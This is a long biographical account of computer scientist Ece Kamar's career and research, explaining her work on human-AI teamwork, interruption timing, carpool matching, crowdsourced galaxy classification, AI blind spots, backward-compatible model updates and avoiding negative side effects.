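# Ece Kamar: career and research, from Harvard to Microsoft's AI Frontiers lab

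## Studies at Sabancı University and Harvard, to 2010

Ece Kamar is a computer scientist from Turkey who researches artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with people. She earned her first degree at Sabancı University, where she later held an adjunct post, and a doctorate at Harvard before joining Microsoft as a researcher in 2010. She later advised its internal committee on AI and ethics, and went on to lead AI Frontiers, a lab that develops AI models and tools.

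Turkish students took a nationwide exam at the end of high school and chose a university and a major at the same time. In an interview with Nicole Halmi in *Role Models in AI*, Kamar recalled how hard that choice was. She did not own a computer and thought computer science was for people who were keen on games. So she picked a new university where students could declare a major later, and took her first programming class there. Half the class were women, only a few students had prior experience, and the work suited her because she liked puzzles.

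A professor of computational linguistics noticed Kamar's good results and offered her a summer research project. The *Alumni profile* published by Harvard's engineering school describes what seems to be the same project, machine-learning systems meant to improve spell-checking for Turkish. Sabancı University dates her bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering to 2005 and her Harvard doctorate to 2010.

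### Barbara Grosz and the computer as teammate

At Harvard, Kamar first planned to continue working on language. Through the 1970s and 1980s, her adviser, Barbara Grosz, had worked on programs that could hold a conversation, and much of the difficulty was in understanding what people meant beyond their literal words. Someone who says a room is warm usually wants another person to cool it. In *AI evolution*, a Harvard Gazette profile from the early 2000s, Grosz said a computer might reply only that it had recorded the fact. To reply usefully, it has to work out what the speaker wants to achieve, which is a problem of collaboration. Like Grosz, Kamar moved from language to collaboration, while she was a student.

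Grosz complained that people had to adapt to ordinary software. A program that cannot find a file shows an error message and waits. Grosz wanted it to keep looking in other folders, tell the user it was doing so, and offer a way to stop the search. For almost any task, she said, "you'd rather have it be your partner, not an (unthinking) servant". She, her colleague Stuart Shieber and their students had built a small example, Writer's Aid, which searched for bibliographic references while an author wrote.

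Human-computer collaboration is work in which a person and a computer system pursue a shared goal and each adapts to what the other knows and does. This takes more than dividing up the tasks, as Kamar, Gal and Grosz illustrate in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (2009) with two cooks, Alice and Bob, who are giving a dinner party. Alice makes the main course and Bob makes the appetizer. If each cared only about their own dish, Alice would have no reason to tell Bob that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. She has a reason because she is also committed to the whole dinner, including Bob's part of it.

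The formal theory behind this is SharedPlans, which Grosz developed with the computer scientist Sarit Kraus. Grosz and Kraus (1996) faulted an earlier version for leaving out an agent's commitment to the success of a partner's actions. (An "agent" in this literature is any decision-maker, human or computer.) They also pointed out that partners often begin without a complete "recipe", or set of steps, for what they will do together. Looking back on this research in *Multi-Agent Systems*, Gal and Grosz (2022) treat the shared goal as the defining mark of collaboration. A self-driving car has to coordinate with the drivers around it, but they are not a team because they are not trying to get to the same place. Gal and Grosz also conclude that designers have to build the ability to collaborate into a system from the start.

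A teammate committed to a partner's success must still decide what to do at a given moment, because helping takes time and attention, and the partner may have to change plans to use the help. In a summary of the planned thesis, *Managing Helpful Behavior in Collaborative Activities of Heterogeneous Agent Groups*, Kamar considered how, when and in what form help should arise given these demands. The finished 2010 dissertation is titled *Reasoning Effectively Under Uncertainty for Human-Computer Teamwork*.

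### Deciding when to help

Older theories of teamwork answered the question with fixed rules, such as requiring an agent to tell the whole group whenever it finds that a goal has become impossible. These rules ignore the cost of the message. To weigh that cost, an agent must estimate what its partner is doing, which is difficult because Alice does not know which appetizer Bob has chosen.

Kamar, Grosz and the postdoctoral fellow Ya'akov (Kobi) Gal represented this uncertainty with a probabilistic recipe tree. The top of the tree is the whole action, making dinner, and the branching points below it are of two kinds. At an AND node every branch has to happen, as when the dinner needs both an appetizer and a main course. At an OR node only one branch will happen, and each has a probability. In the paper's example, Alice gives mushroom puffs a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest between two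 salads. The chance that a plan succeeds is calculated from the bottom of the tree up, by multiplying the branches' chances of success at each AND node and taking their weighted average at each OR node. Costs are calculated in a similar way, but are added at AND nodes instead of multiplied.

The tree is more compact than the alternative, a list of every complete plan with its own probability. If each action has up to *n* recipes, each recipe has up to *m* steps, and the plan goes *d* levels deep, the number of complete plans grows as *n* to the power *m*^*d*, while the tree grows as (*nm*)^*d*. If all three are 3, there are about 7.6 trillion plans, but the tree has on the order of 729 nodes.

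To decide whether to help, the agent compares two trees, one representing how it expects the group's plan to go without help and the other how it expects the plan to go with help. For each, it computes the expected value to the group minus the expected cost of the work. It should share a piece of information if doing so raises this net value by more than the cost of communicating. The second tree already includes the cost of a helpful action, such as buying an ingredient, so the agent should take the action if it raises the net value at all. To decide whether to ask a question, the agent makes the same kind of comparison but averages over the answers it might get.

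Here is an example of the rule, with invented numbers. Bob notices that there are no tomatoes in the kitchen. He thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice is planning a tomato sauce and a 40% chance that she is planning a cream sauce. A successful dinner is worth 100 points to the two of them. Without tomatoes, the tomato sauce has a 20% chance of working out, and any other sauce has a 90% chance. If Bob says nothing, the expected value of the dinner is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 48 points. If he tells Alice, she can switch, and the value rises to 90. The gain is 42 points, so if finding Alice would lose them 10 points, Bob should tell her. If he had put the chance of a tomato sauce at only 10%, the gain would have been 7 points and he should have kept cooking.

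Suppose Bob could also go to the market, which would subtract 30 points but raise the chance of tomato sauce to 90%. This would be a net gain of 12 points over doing nothing, so it also passes the rule, although telling Alice is plainly better. This happens because the rule is applied to one act at a time. Kamar and colleagues listed rules about who should help, when and how as future work.

They tested the method in Colored Trails, a board game for research on decision-making, with computer programs as the players. To move onto a square, a player gives up a chip of the same color. One player, the observer, could see traps on the board that the partner could not, and could give the partner chips or a warning, always at a cost. The main goal was worth 100 points and each smaller goal 10, and the researchers averaged scores over 500 games. Observers who followed the rule for giving away chips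 did significantly better than those who gave chips at random or never gave any, but mainly when they had good information about the partner's chips. When they had little, the rule did no better than never helping, except at one cost level.

In the tests of communication, the two strategies that calculated when to communicate, informing and asking, together matched or beat always informing and never communicating. Informing worked best when the observer had good information about the partner's needs. Asking helped when traps appeared often, since the partner then had good reason to expect changes it could not see. The tests used programs that share a scoring rule and are assumed to always tell the truth, so they don't show whether a person would welcome the help.

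### Interruptions and how people judge them

Kamar tested that in the case of interruptions. *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities in Collaborative Human-Computer Settings* (Kamar, Grosz and Sarne, 2007) describes a driver who can see the weather changing and a navigation system that has no sensors to detect it. The system may need to ask the driver, but a badly timed question interferes with driving.

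To work out when a question is worth it, Kamar started from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It consists of states (where the car is, which roads are jammed), actions (the next turn), transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each new state) and rewards (here, perhaps, minutes saved). A policy assigns an action to every state, and to solve the process is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value of a state *s* is its reward plus the average value of what may come next, under the best available action *a*:

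V(s) = R(s) + max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. For a single decision-maker who sees everything this is manageable. With two, each seeing only part of the situation, the work of finding an exact solution can grow doubly exponentially with the number of steps.

Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013) give the fullest account of this research in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*. They avoid the problem by using the fact that partners in many human-computer teams work mostly alone and only occasionally have to act together. The driver, for example, drives while the system searches for routes. Their algorithm first plans over kinds of action, "separate" or "joint", for each step. Ten steps with one kind of joint action give 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences. For each sequence,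 the algorithm finds the best that one partner could do alone and combines that with the other partner's prospects. It then picks the sequence with the best total. When at least one partner's own task is fully observable, the computation grows exponentially rather than doubly exponentially. This reduction depends on the assumption that both partners have the same information, which is often untrue and was untrue in the game used in the experiment.

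In that game, a person and a computer agent each chase a moving goal on a six-by-six board for ten rounds, and both receive their joint score. The person can see both goals. The agent sees its own goal only at the start and then has to guess where it is. Once per game, it may interrupt the person to ask for the goal's location, and if the person agrees, both players lose a move. The agent asks when it estimates that interrupting would raise the joint score. The person, who can see the goal, can in principle work out the true effect on the score, which may be a loss.

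The study had 26 participants, aged 19 to 46. Each had a 20-minute tutorial, played 25 to 35 games and earned money in proportion to their results. The researchers varied the round in which the interruption came and its true benefit to the team, which ranged from a small loss (−1.5) to a large gain (6.0). They also varied what participants believed about their partner, which was always a computer. In 540 games, participants thought they were playing with a computer. In the other 228, the researchers told them, with approval from Harvard's human-subjects committee, that the partner was a person. Participants accepted the interruption at the following rates:

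| True benefit to the team | "Computer", round 3 | "Computer", round 5 | "Computer", round 7 | "Person", round 3 | "Person", round 5 | "Person", round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16% | 16% | 41% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 70% | 81% | 72% | 94% | 100% |
| 3.5 | 91% | 97% | 79% | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| 6.0 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The benefit to the team mattered most to whether people accepted an interruption. They accepted most that clearly helped and turned down most that did harm. Whether they thought their partner was a person or a computer made a large difference, but only when the gain was small: in round 3, people agreed to 72% of requests when they thought a person was asking and 27% when they thought a computer was.

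The researchers had expected people to judge better near the end of the game, when there is less to calculate. Instead, people became readier to accept small losses as well as small gains, probably because stopping late disrupts their own task less. The benefit to the person's own task also predicted acceptance better than the benefit to the agent's, even though only the sum of the two affected anyone's score or pay. Kamar and colleagues suggest this may reflect distrust of computers or the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one has been given.

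The sample is small for such fine distinctions. The 228 "person" games cover twelve conditions, with about 19 games in each. The significance tests compare games rather than people, although the same 26 people played all the games, so the very low p-values probably overstate the certainty. The gap at small gains is wide enough that I expect it to remain under a stricter test, but its exact size is doubtful.

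The researchers then trained two standard machine-learning methods to predict whether a person would accept. The simple rule "people accept whatever benefits the team" was right 82% of the time, and a model trained on everyone's games reached 85%. Models fitted to one person at a time reached only 77% when they used every available feature, because there were fewer than 30 games per person to learn from. With only two features, the benefit to the person and the benefit to the agent, a personal model reached 84%. A mixture that chose between the general and personal models reached 88%. This is a modest improvement over the simple rule, and most of the predictive accuracy comes from the original calculation of benefit.

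A system can therefore calculate the team's benefit correctly and still make a request that the person refuses. In *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork* (2009), an earlier report of the same experiment, Kamar, Gal and Grosz concluded that designers have to consider both the actual benefit of an interruption and how people perceive it. They deliberately kept the game simple and did not claim that its strategies were ready for real applications. The dissertation's practical test was in ridesharing, which Kamar had worked on as an intern and fellow at Microsoft Research.

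## Researcher at Microsoft Research and work with Eric Horvitz

Kamar first went to Microsoft Research as an intern in 2007. She was studying interruptions at Harvard and had been reading papers on similar problems by Eric Horvitz and his team in Redmond, Washington. In a 2018 podcast interview with Microsoft Research, she said she liked the team's writing and choice of applications, and that she enjoyed the first summer enough to come back for a second in 2008.

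Between the two internships, in February 2008, she won one of the twelve fellowships that Microsoft Research gave to PhD students that year, two of them at Harvard. According to Harvard SEAS's *Two computer science students named Microsoft Research Fellows* (2008), each fellow received two years of tuition and living expenses, a conference allowance, a salaried internship, a tablet computer and a dinner at Bill Gates's home. Kamar told the school that Microsoft Research "is really doing research, which is often surprising to outsiders", and that it judged itself by how much it published.

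Kamar joined Microsoft Research when she finished her doctorate in 2010. In the January 2018 podcast, she said she had been there for more than seven years, in the same group and under the same manager. The group, Adaptive Systems and Interaction, worked on spoken dialogue systems, location-based services, and general methods for machine learning and decision-making, and it built models of the people who would use these systems. Microsoft Research's *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group* lists Horvitz, Rich Caruana and Debadeepta Dey as members, all of whom worked with Kamar on blind spots.

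Horvitz studied biophysics and went to Stanford to learn how brains produce minds, but moved into AI in the mid-1980s. In Microsoft Research's *AI and Our Future With Machines with Dr. Eric Horvitz* (2017), he explains that his dissertation was about acting well when there is little time to think. In one example, a patient is gasping for breath and has one of two conditions that need different treatments. A program can keep reasoning to get a better answer, but the patient is getting worse, so it has to estimate what more thinking is worth. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the similar question of whether to collect more data before acting. Horvitz came to Microsoft when it bought a start-up he had helped to found. He planned to stay six months at most, but almost 25 years later he was managing director of Microsoft Research.

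In her thesis, Kamar asked when a person's answer is worth interrupting them for. She later applied this question to large numbers of people in much of her work with Horvitz.

### Ridesharing

Kamar and Horvitz's first major project together was about carpools. Unlike the partners in Kamar's thesis, who shared a goal, commuters each want to get to work cheaply and on time, so a system has to give them a reason to cooperate. *Collaboration and Shared Plans in the Open World* (Kamar and Horvitz, 2009) describes a prototype called ABC (Agent-Based Carpool), which Kamar worked on during an internship.

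ABC first estimates what a trip costs each person by pricing the minutes of travel, any change to the departure time, and any minutes missed from meetings in the person's online calendar. For drivers, it adds the cost of fuel and the mental effort of driving. A shared ride's value to a person is the cost of driving alone minus the cost of the shared ride, and a carpool's value is the sum of these values for everyone in it.

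For any possible group, ABC then searches for the best plan, varying the route, the order of stops, the departure time, and pick-up points within the distance each passenger is willing to go. It also has to divide all the commuters into groups that fit in a car. This is a version of the set-cover problem, which takes too long to solve exactly, so ABC uses a faster approximate method. It leaves people to drive alone if no carpool would help.

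A carpool can benefit the group but leave the driver worse off, so the system needs payments. Kamar and Horvitz started from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, under which people pay for any loss they cause others and are paid for any gain they bring them. In a made-up example, a ride saves the passenger $5 and the detour costs the driver $2. The passenger pays $2 and the driver receives $5, so each is $3 better off than driving alone. If the matching is optimal, nobody can do better under this rule by lying about their costs.

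However, the system has collected $2 and paid out $5. On real commuting data, covering the shortfall would have used up 55% to 79% of the value the carpools created. Kamar and Horvitz therefore added a rule that reduces each person's gain until the payments balance. In the example, the passenger would pay $3.50, all of it to the driver, and each would be $1.50 better off. The rule removes the guarantee of honesty, which ABC's approximate matching had already weakened. Kamar and Horvitz thought cheating would be hard in practice because commuters know little about each other, but they left a proper analysis for later.

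They tested ABC on GPS records from 215 Microsoft employees and spouses, mostly in the Seattle area, who had kept receivers in their cars for several weeks. From 7,377 trips they extracted a typical morning and evening commute for each person. With driving valued at 7 cents a mile and time at an average of $4.80 an hour, ABC's plans cut the number of commutes by 41% and the total cost by 14%, and would have saved about 84 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The cost fell less than the number of commutes, presumably because detours and changed departure times offset part of the saving.

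These savings are hypothetical, since nobody in the study shared a ride. The recordings were also spread over five years, so some of the people ABC matched were probably not commuting in the same period. Savings shrank as the price of time rose, and $4.80 an hour is low for Microsoft employees. The model also left out the awkwardness of riding with a stranger, which Kamar and Horvitz suggested adding as another cost. Kamar later told Harvard SEAS that the work had been "transformative", because at school she had focused on abstract problems.

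### Galaxy Zoo and the value of one more vote

In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers sort images from an automated sky survey into six classes, such as elliptical galaxies, clockwise spirals and stars. By 2012, they had cast more than 34 million votes on 886,000 objects. Many people voted on each object, including easy ones, so there was reason to think some of the effort was unnecessary.

Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, built a system called CrowdSynth to decide when to stop asking. It has two predictive models, both trained on past votes. One predicts the final classification from 453 features of the image, the votes so far and the voters' track records. The other predicts what the next volunteer will say. A planner uses both to calculate the value of information in the current state *s*:

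VOI(s) = V_ask(s) − V_stop(s)

V_stop is the expected reward for giving the most likely answer now, and V_ask is the expected reward for getting at least one more vote first, minus the cost of votes. The system asks for another vote if V_ask is greater than V_stop.

V_ask is hard to calculate because a single vote rarely changes the answer. For some galaxies, even ten more identical votes would not change the system's prediction. A planner that looks only a few votes ahead would calculate no benefit and stop, although 30 more votes might well have corrected a mistake. Looking further ahead is difficult because the number of possible vote sequences grows exponentially with their length, and galaxies in the data had 44 votes on average.

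To solve this, the program simulates 2,000 ways the voting might go, each ending with a "correct" answer drawn from the model's own probabilities, and checks how well it would have done by stopping at each point. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and a vote costs 1 cent. In one simulated future, the prediction becomes right at the fifth vote and stays right. In another, this happens at the twentieth. The best single stopping point is 20 votes, which earns 80 cents either way. If the program could choose separately for each future, it would earn 95 cents in the first and 80 in the second, or 87.5 cents on average. The 80-cent estimate is too low because a real system can adjust as votes come in, and the 87.5-cent estimate is too high because it relies on hindsight. Kamar and colleagues tried both methods and found that the optimistic one worked better when votes were cheap. When votes were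 expensive, no method beat asking nobody and relying on the image features.

They tested the system by replaying 44,350 recorded votes on 1,000 galaxies. The optimistic method reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and with 47% it was as accurate as with all of them.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the volunteers' eventual consensus. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least 80% of all the votes on a galaxy supported it, and labeled the galaxy undecidable if no answer reached that level. This is a reasonable substitute for the truth, since astronomers agree with the 80% rule in more than 90% of cases. The system learned to predict the consensus from about 628,000 galaxies that volunteers had already classified, so a new project without that history could not expect the same savings at first.

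### Hybrid intelligence

Kamar called this kind of research "hybrid intelligence", meaning combining human and machine abilities so that each covers the other's weaknesses. In *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, Kamar (2016) argues that designers should plan for human help in training, use and testing instead of building AI systems to function alone. To ask for help sensibly, a system needs an estimate of its own ability, a model of the people who might help, and a way to weigh the benefits of asking against the drawbacks.

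Some follow-up work dealt with the limits of the Galaxy Zoo study. CrowdExplorer, a 2013 system, learned about its workers as they worked, so it did not need a large archive of votes. Kamar and her collaborators also studied the people doing the work. They trained a model to predict when a Galaxy Zoo volunteer was about to leave, and used it to time a message about how helpful the person's contributions were. In a live trial, volunteers who saw the message at the predicted moment did significantly more work.

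Even so, Kamar thought the role of "helper" might be too narrow in the long run. The driver of a partly automated car, for example, takes an active part in the driving rather than waiting for the car to ask a question. She wanted AI systems to become team members that also consider how to support their human partners, an idea related to the subject of her thesis.

### Finding blind spots

A system that asks for help when its confidence is low has a serious weakness, because it can also be wrong when its confidence is high. Researchers call these errors "unknown unknowns", and Kamar also calls them blind spots. They usually come from gaps in the training data. On the Microsoft Research podcast, she gave the example of a face-recognition system that fails on dark-skinned people because its training data included too few of them.

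*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler example. Someone trains a program to tell cats from dogs, but all the dogs in the training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown. Color separates the two perfectly, so the program may learn to use color and ignore whiskers and noses. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. People usually check the examples on which the program is least confident, so they would miss the white dog.

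The method needs no access to the program's internal workings or training data. The user picks a label for which mistakes are serious, such as "cat", and collects the cases to which the program confidently gave that label. People can check only some of these cases.

The algorithm first groups the cases and gives each group a short description based on visible features. It favors groups whose members resemble each other in both features and confidence, because the program probably reached similar predictions for similar reasons. If the program misclassified one white chihuahua, it probably misclassified the others too. Choosing the best set of groups is another set-cover problem, which the researchers again solved approximately.

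The second step is to decide which groups to check. This is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Finding an error earns 1 point, minus a deduction for the person's effort. The algorithm first checks one case from each group. After that, it picks the group with the highest total when its average reward so far is added to a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for groups that have rarely been checked, so the algorithm doesn't drop a group just because one case had no error.

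A group has a limited number of cases, unlike a slot machine, which can be played indefinitely. Each check removes a case, so old results become less informative about those that remain. The algorithm reduces the weight of an old result according to how much the group has shrunk since then. If 40 cases remained when the result was recorded and 20 remain now, it gets half weight.

In a test with 25,000 pictures, Lakkaraju and colleagues recreated the cat-and-dog example by training a program only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. The groups that the algorithm found included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. It checked the two groups of dogs often and the white cats much less, which was appropriate because the program's training data included white cats. The full method did better than checking random pictures, the least confident predictions, or the pictures least like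 the training data. When given the same groups, the bandit step also did better than every standard alternative on three of four datasets.

The fourth dataset had the most natural kind of gap. The researchers trained a program on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, and an existing bandit method did slightly better than theirs. They had created the blind spots in the other three datasets by removing whole categories from the training data, so the errors were likely to occur in clusters, as their method assumes. The method also assumes that the available features can describe the clusters, because no algorithm can do better than blind search if nothing in the data distinguishes the mistakes.

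*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to programs that learn by trial and error in a simulator. If a driving simulator has no ambulances, a car trained in it will keep driving when it should pull over for one. More practice in the simulator cannot fix this, because the car's model of the road cannot represent an ambulance. The car can still learn where it tends to go wrong if the danger goes along with something it does detect, such as a vehicle's size, and ask a person for help there. It learns this from people who either demonstrate the task or correct it as it acts. One correction proves that a situation contains a blind spot, but the situation may be unsafe even after many uneventful passes, since an ambulance may not have come yet.

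The researchers tested this in two simple video games, with a program standing in for the human. In a version of Flappy Bird with a tolerant teacher, a player that never asked for help scored about −316, and one that always asked scored about 13. After learning from corrections, the player asked 14% of the time and scored −125, avoiding many of the costly errors but far from all. After learning from one form of demonstration, it scored −373, worse than never asking, because the expert flew so carefully that the player never saw the dangerous situations its own habits would lead to.

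### Views on automation

Kamar's public statements from these years follow from this research. In an undated Harvard SEAS profile, probably from 2016 or later, she said that an artificial intelligence system built to "function alone" will have no value for people. She argued that researchers should study collaboration while they build a system, not afterwards. The introduction to Halmi's interview, from about the winter of 2017–18, gives her view that important tasks are unlikely ever to be fully automated.

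Her main reason was that people and machines have different strengths. Machines do well on repetitive tasks with plenty of data, while people have common sense and can adapt to new situations. On the Microsoft Research podcast she cited a study of breast cancer diagnosis in which a machine did nearly as well as radiologists. Because the two made different mistakes, combining them reduced the human error rate by 85%. She expected some jobs to disappear, but said she knew from her own work how hard it was to automate even small tasks.

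By late 2026, AI models working alone often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

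## Research manager, adviser and public service

When Microsoft Research (2018) interviewed Kamar for its podcast in January 2018, she was a senior researcher in Horvitz's group. Within about five years she was managing research and was deputy director of the company's Redmond lab, although Microsoft's pages do not date either promotion. Global AI Community's *Ece Kamar*, a speaker page for a session on generative AI, lists her as a partner research manager ("partner" is a senior rank at Microsoft). Microsoft Research calls her deputy lab director in its description of a podcast about GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, so she probably held that post by then. She may have held both titles at once. According to an undated Microsoft page, she also oversaw the company's research on human-centered AI.

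In two of her main projects from these years, a system does well on the measure its designers chose but still works badly for the people around it.

### Updates in human-AI teams

A doctor uses software to predict which patients will soon be back in the hospital, and enrolls those patients in a costly support program. The software is right 95% of the time. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, keeps trusting the software, and makes the wrong decision for some of them.

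The example comes from a project led by Gagan Bansal of the University of Washington, with Kamar, Horvitz and others. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure the problem, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gave a shorter account. In software engineering, an update is "backward compatible" if older programs still work with it. Here, the user's sense of when to trust the AI takes the place of the older program.

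Ideally, the new model would be right wherever the old model was right and the user trusted it. A developer with thousands of users cannot track what each of them trusts, so the researchers defined a compatibility score that does not depend on the user. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

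Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new one is right on 90, including 72 of those 80, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. Eight of its ten mistakes are on cases the old model got right, where users have had no reason to be careful.

To see how people react, the researchers built a web game and hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each player worked with an AI called Marvin to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press "compute" and get the right answer for no reward. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Since Marvin was right 80% of the time, always accepting earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). The true labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task. But Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern,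 such as "blue squares", and players could earn money by learning it.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the mistakes kept the same pattern. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the pattern so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got a version that failed on some objects the old one had handled correctly. These players did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn a new pattern. The compatible update improved the results.

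The payments made this outcome likely. A player who always knows when Marvin is wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents afterwards, a gain of 15 cents over the last 75 objects. Accepting a single wrong answer costs 16 cents, more than the whole gain. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate fields like medicine. Where mistakes matter less, a better model could be worth some confusion. The players also had no knowledge of their own to check Marvin's answers against, while a doctor might notice that a prediction looked strange.

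Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. For each of three tasks, they trained a model on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000. Quality in the table is the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who reoffended, defaulted or died than to a random person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

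| Task | Type of model | Quality, old | Quality, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

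Every new model was better than its predecessor, but each got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. This can happen because quality depends on how a model ranks people, while compatibility depends on its yes-or-no answers. A jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is also larger than most updates, so routine updates are probably less disruptive.

As a remedy, the researchers changed what the new model is trained to minimize. The usual quantity is a loss, L, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. They added a second term:

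new loss = L + λ · D

D equals L on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts twice. A higher λ makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. In tests on the three tasks, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later ones reduced it more. The team also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this also pushed it to copy the old model's mistakes.

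A single score treats all users alike, although each has seen different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapted the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off a lot for some groups of users and very little for others. Kamar also continued with the subject, and ML Anthology's *Kamar, Ece* lists a 2021 paper of hers on the same trade-off and a 2022 paper on performance and bias when people and AI work together on hiring.

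### Negative side effects

A self-driving car that minimizes travel time will drive through a puddle at full speed and may soak a pedestrian. The goal is reasonable and the car pursues it correctly, but its model of the road doesn't represent wet pedestrians. This is a negative side effect, an unintended harm that a system causes while pursuing its assigned goal because its model of the task omits something people care about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives a real case from Boston, where self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. "Don't hit obstacles" was a good rule, but the cars were not programmed to edge forward and startle the birds. The developers later added this to the system.

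Sandhya Saisubramanian was a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Shlomo Zilberstein was a professor. Redesigning a system after every complaint is expensive, and each new design needs testing for new risks. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), they and Kamar instead left the original goal alone and added a second one, reducing harm. The system may give up a limited amount of performance on its main task, called the slack, to serve the second goal. In terms of the Markov decision process from Kamar's thesis work, it chooses the policy π that

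minimizes expected harm(π), subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

where V(π) is the expected reward on the main task, V* is the best possible reward and δ is the slack. The task and the harm can have different units, such as minutes and cleaning bills, because the method never adds them together.

One of the test problems, which also appears in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), involves a car on a grid. Each square adds 1 to the route's total at high speed and 2 at low speed. Splashing through a puddle at high speed carries a separate penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near. On an invented route of 20 squares with four puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian, driving fast all the way gives a total of 20 and a penalty of 25. With a slack of 1, the car can slow down once and should do so for the pedestrian, which reduces the penalty to 15. With a slack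 of 4, it can slow down for every puddle and avoid the penalty entirely.

Once the harmful actions are known, the system can calculate how much slack it needs to avoid all harm. It solves the task normally, solves it again with those actions forbidden, and takes the difference, here 24 − 20 = 4. The user sets the limit if the task is impossible without those actions or requires more slack than the user will accept. The system will use all the slack it has, even if the last part prevents very little harm.

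Before any of this, the system has to find out what is harmful. The researchers compared several ways:

- It asks about actions at random and receives the exact penalty. This is the ideal case, but people can rarely put a number on harm.
- It asks a person to approve or reject random actions. A strict person rejects anything harmful and a lenient one rejects only severe harm.
- A person watches it work, stops it when it does something unacceptable and chooses a better action.
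- A person demonstrates the task, and the system treats every difference from its own plan as a sign of harm.
- It tries actions for itself and receives the penalties, preferably in a simulator if mistakes would be dangerous.

The system then trains a statistical model to predict penalties in situations it has not asked about, and makes a new plan.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) reports the tests in most detail. The tests used the driving problem and one in which a robot pushes a box and may dirty a rug. Corrections reduced harm with relatively little feedback. Random questions and strict approval also reduced it considerably after 500 answers. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because the system learned nothing about places the demonstrator never went, a weakness also found in Kamar's earlier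 work on blind spots. When some harm was unavoidable, strict approval did worse, since a plain "no" does not distinguish a small stain from a large one.

The tests used small simulated problems, with an "oracle" in place of a person. In the main driving test, the car's model already recorded puddles and pedestrians, so the car only had to learn that they mattered. When the researchers removed both and left only the car's speed, the car could no longer properly learn which situations made speed harmful. This is a serious practical limit, because designers who did not foresee a harm may also have failed to record the details that predict it.

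The method is also meant only for harm that is undesirable but not dangerous. Because the main task always comes first, a system that has used up its slack will go on causing harm, which would be unacceptable if it could injure someone. The method also can't handle harm that results from a sequence of actions, unless the system can work out how much of the harm each action caused.

For some of these cases, the 2022 paper adds the option of having the person change the surroundings instead of teaching the robot. If the rug covers every route, feedback cannot protect it, but the owner can roll it up. The owner, or a program acting for the owner, picks the change that reduces harm the most after subtracting its cost. The robot then replans, and if it can no longer do its task within the agreed slack, the owner reverses the change. The robot doesn't need to learn anything, but the owner must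 be able to predict its behavior from a few sample runs.

Both approaches depend on users who will put up with slower service and help the machine. A survey in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) offers some evidence that they will. It collected 183 valid responses about each of two cases, a robot vacuum that sprays the wall and a self-driving car that gives a bumpy ride. People generally said they would tolerate mild or moderate harm, give feedback and accept a somewhat worse route. However, the machines were imagined, and people might be less patient with a real one at home. Saisubramanian also listed settings with several agents as future work, a problem that *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) took up.

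### Adviser to Aether

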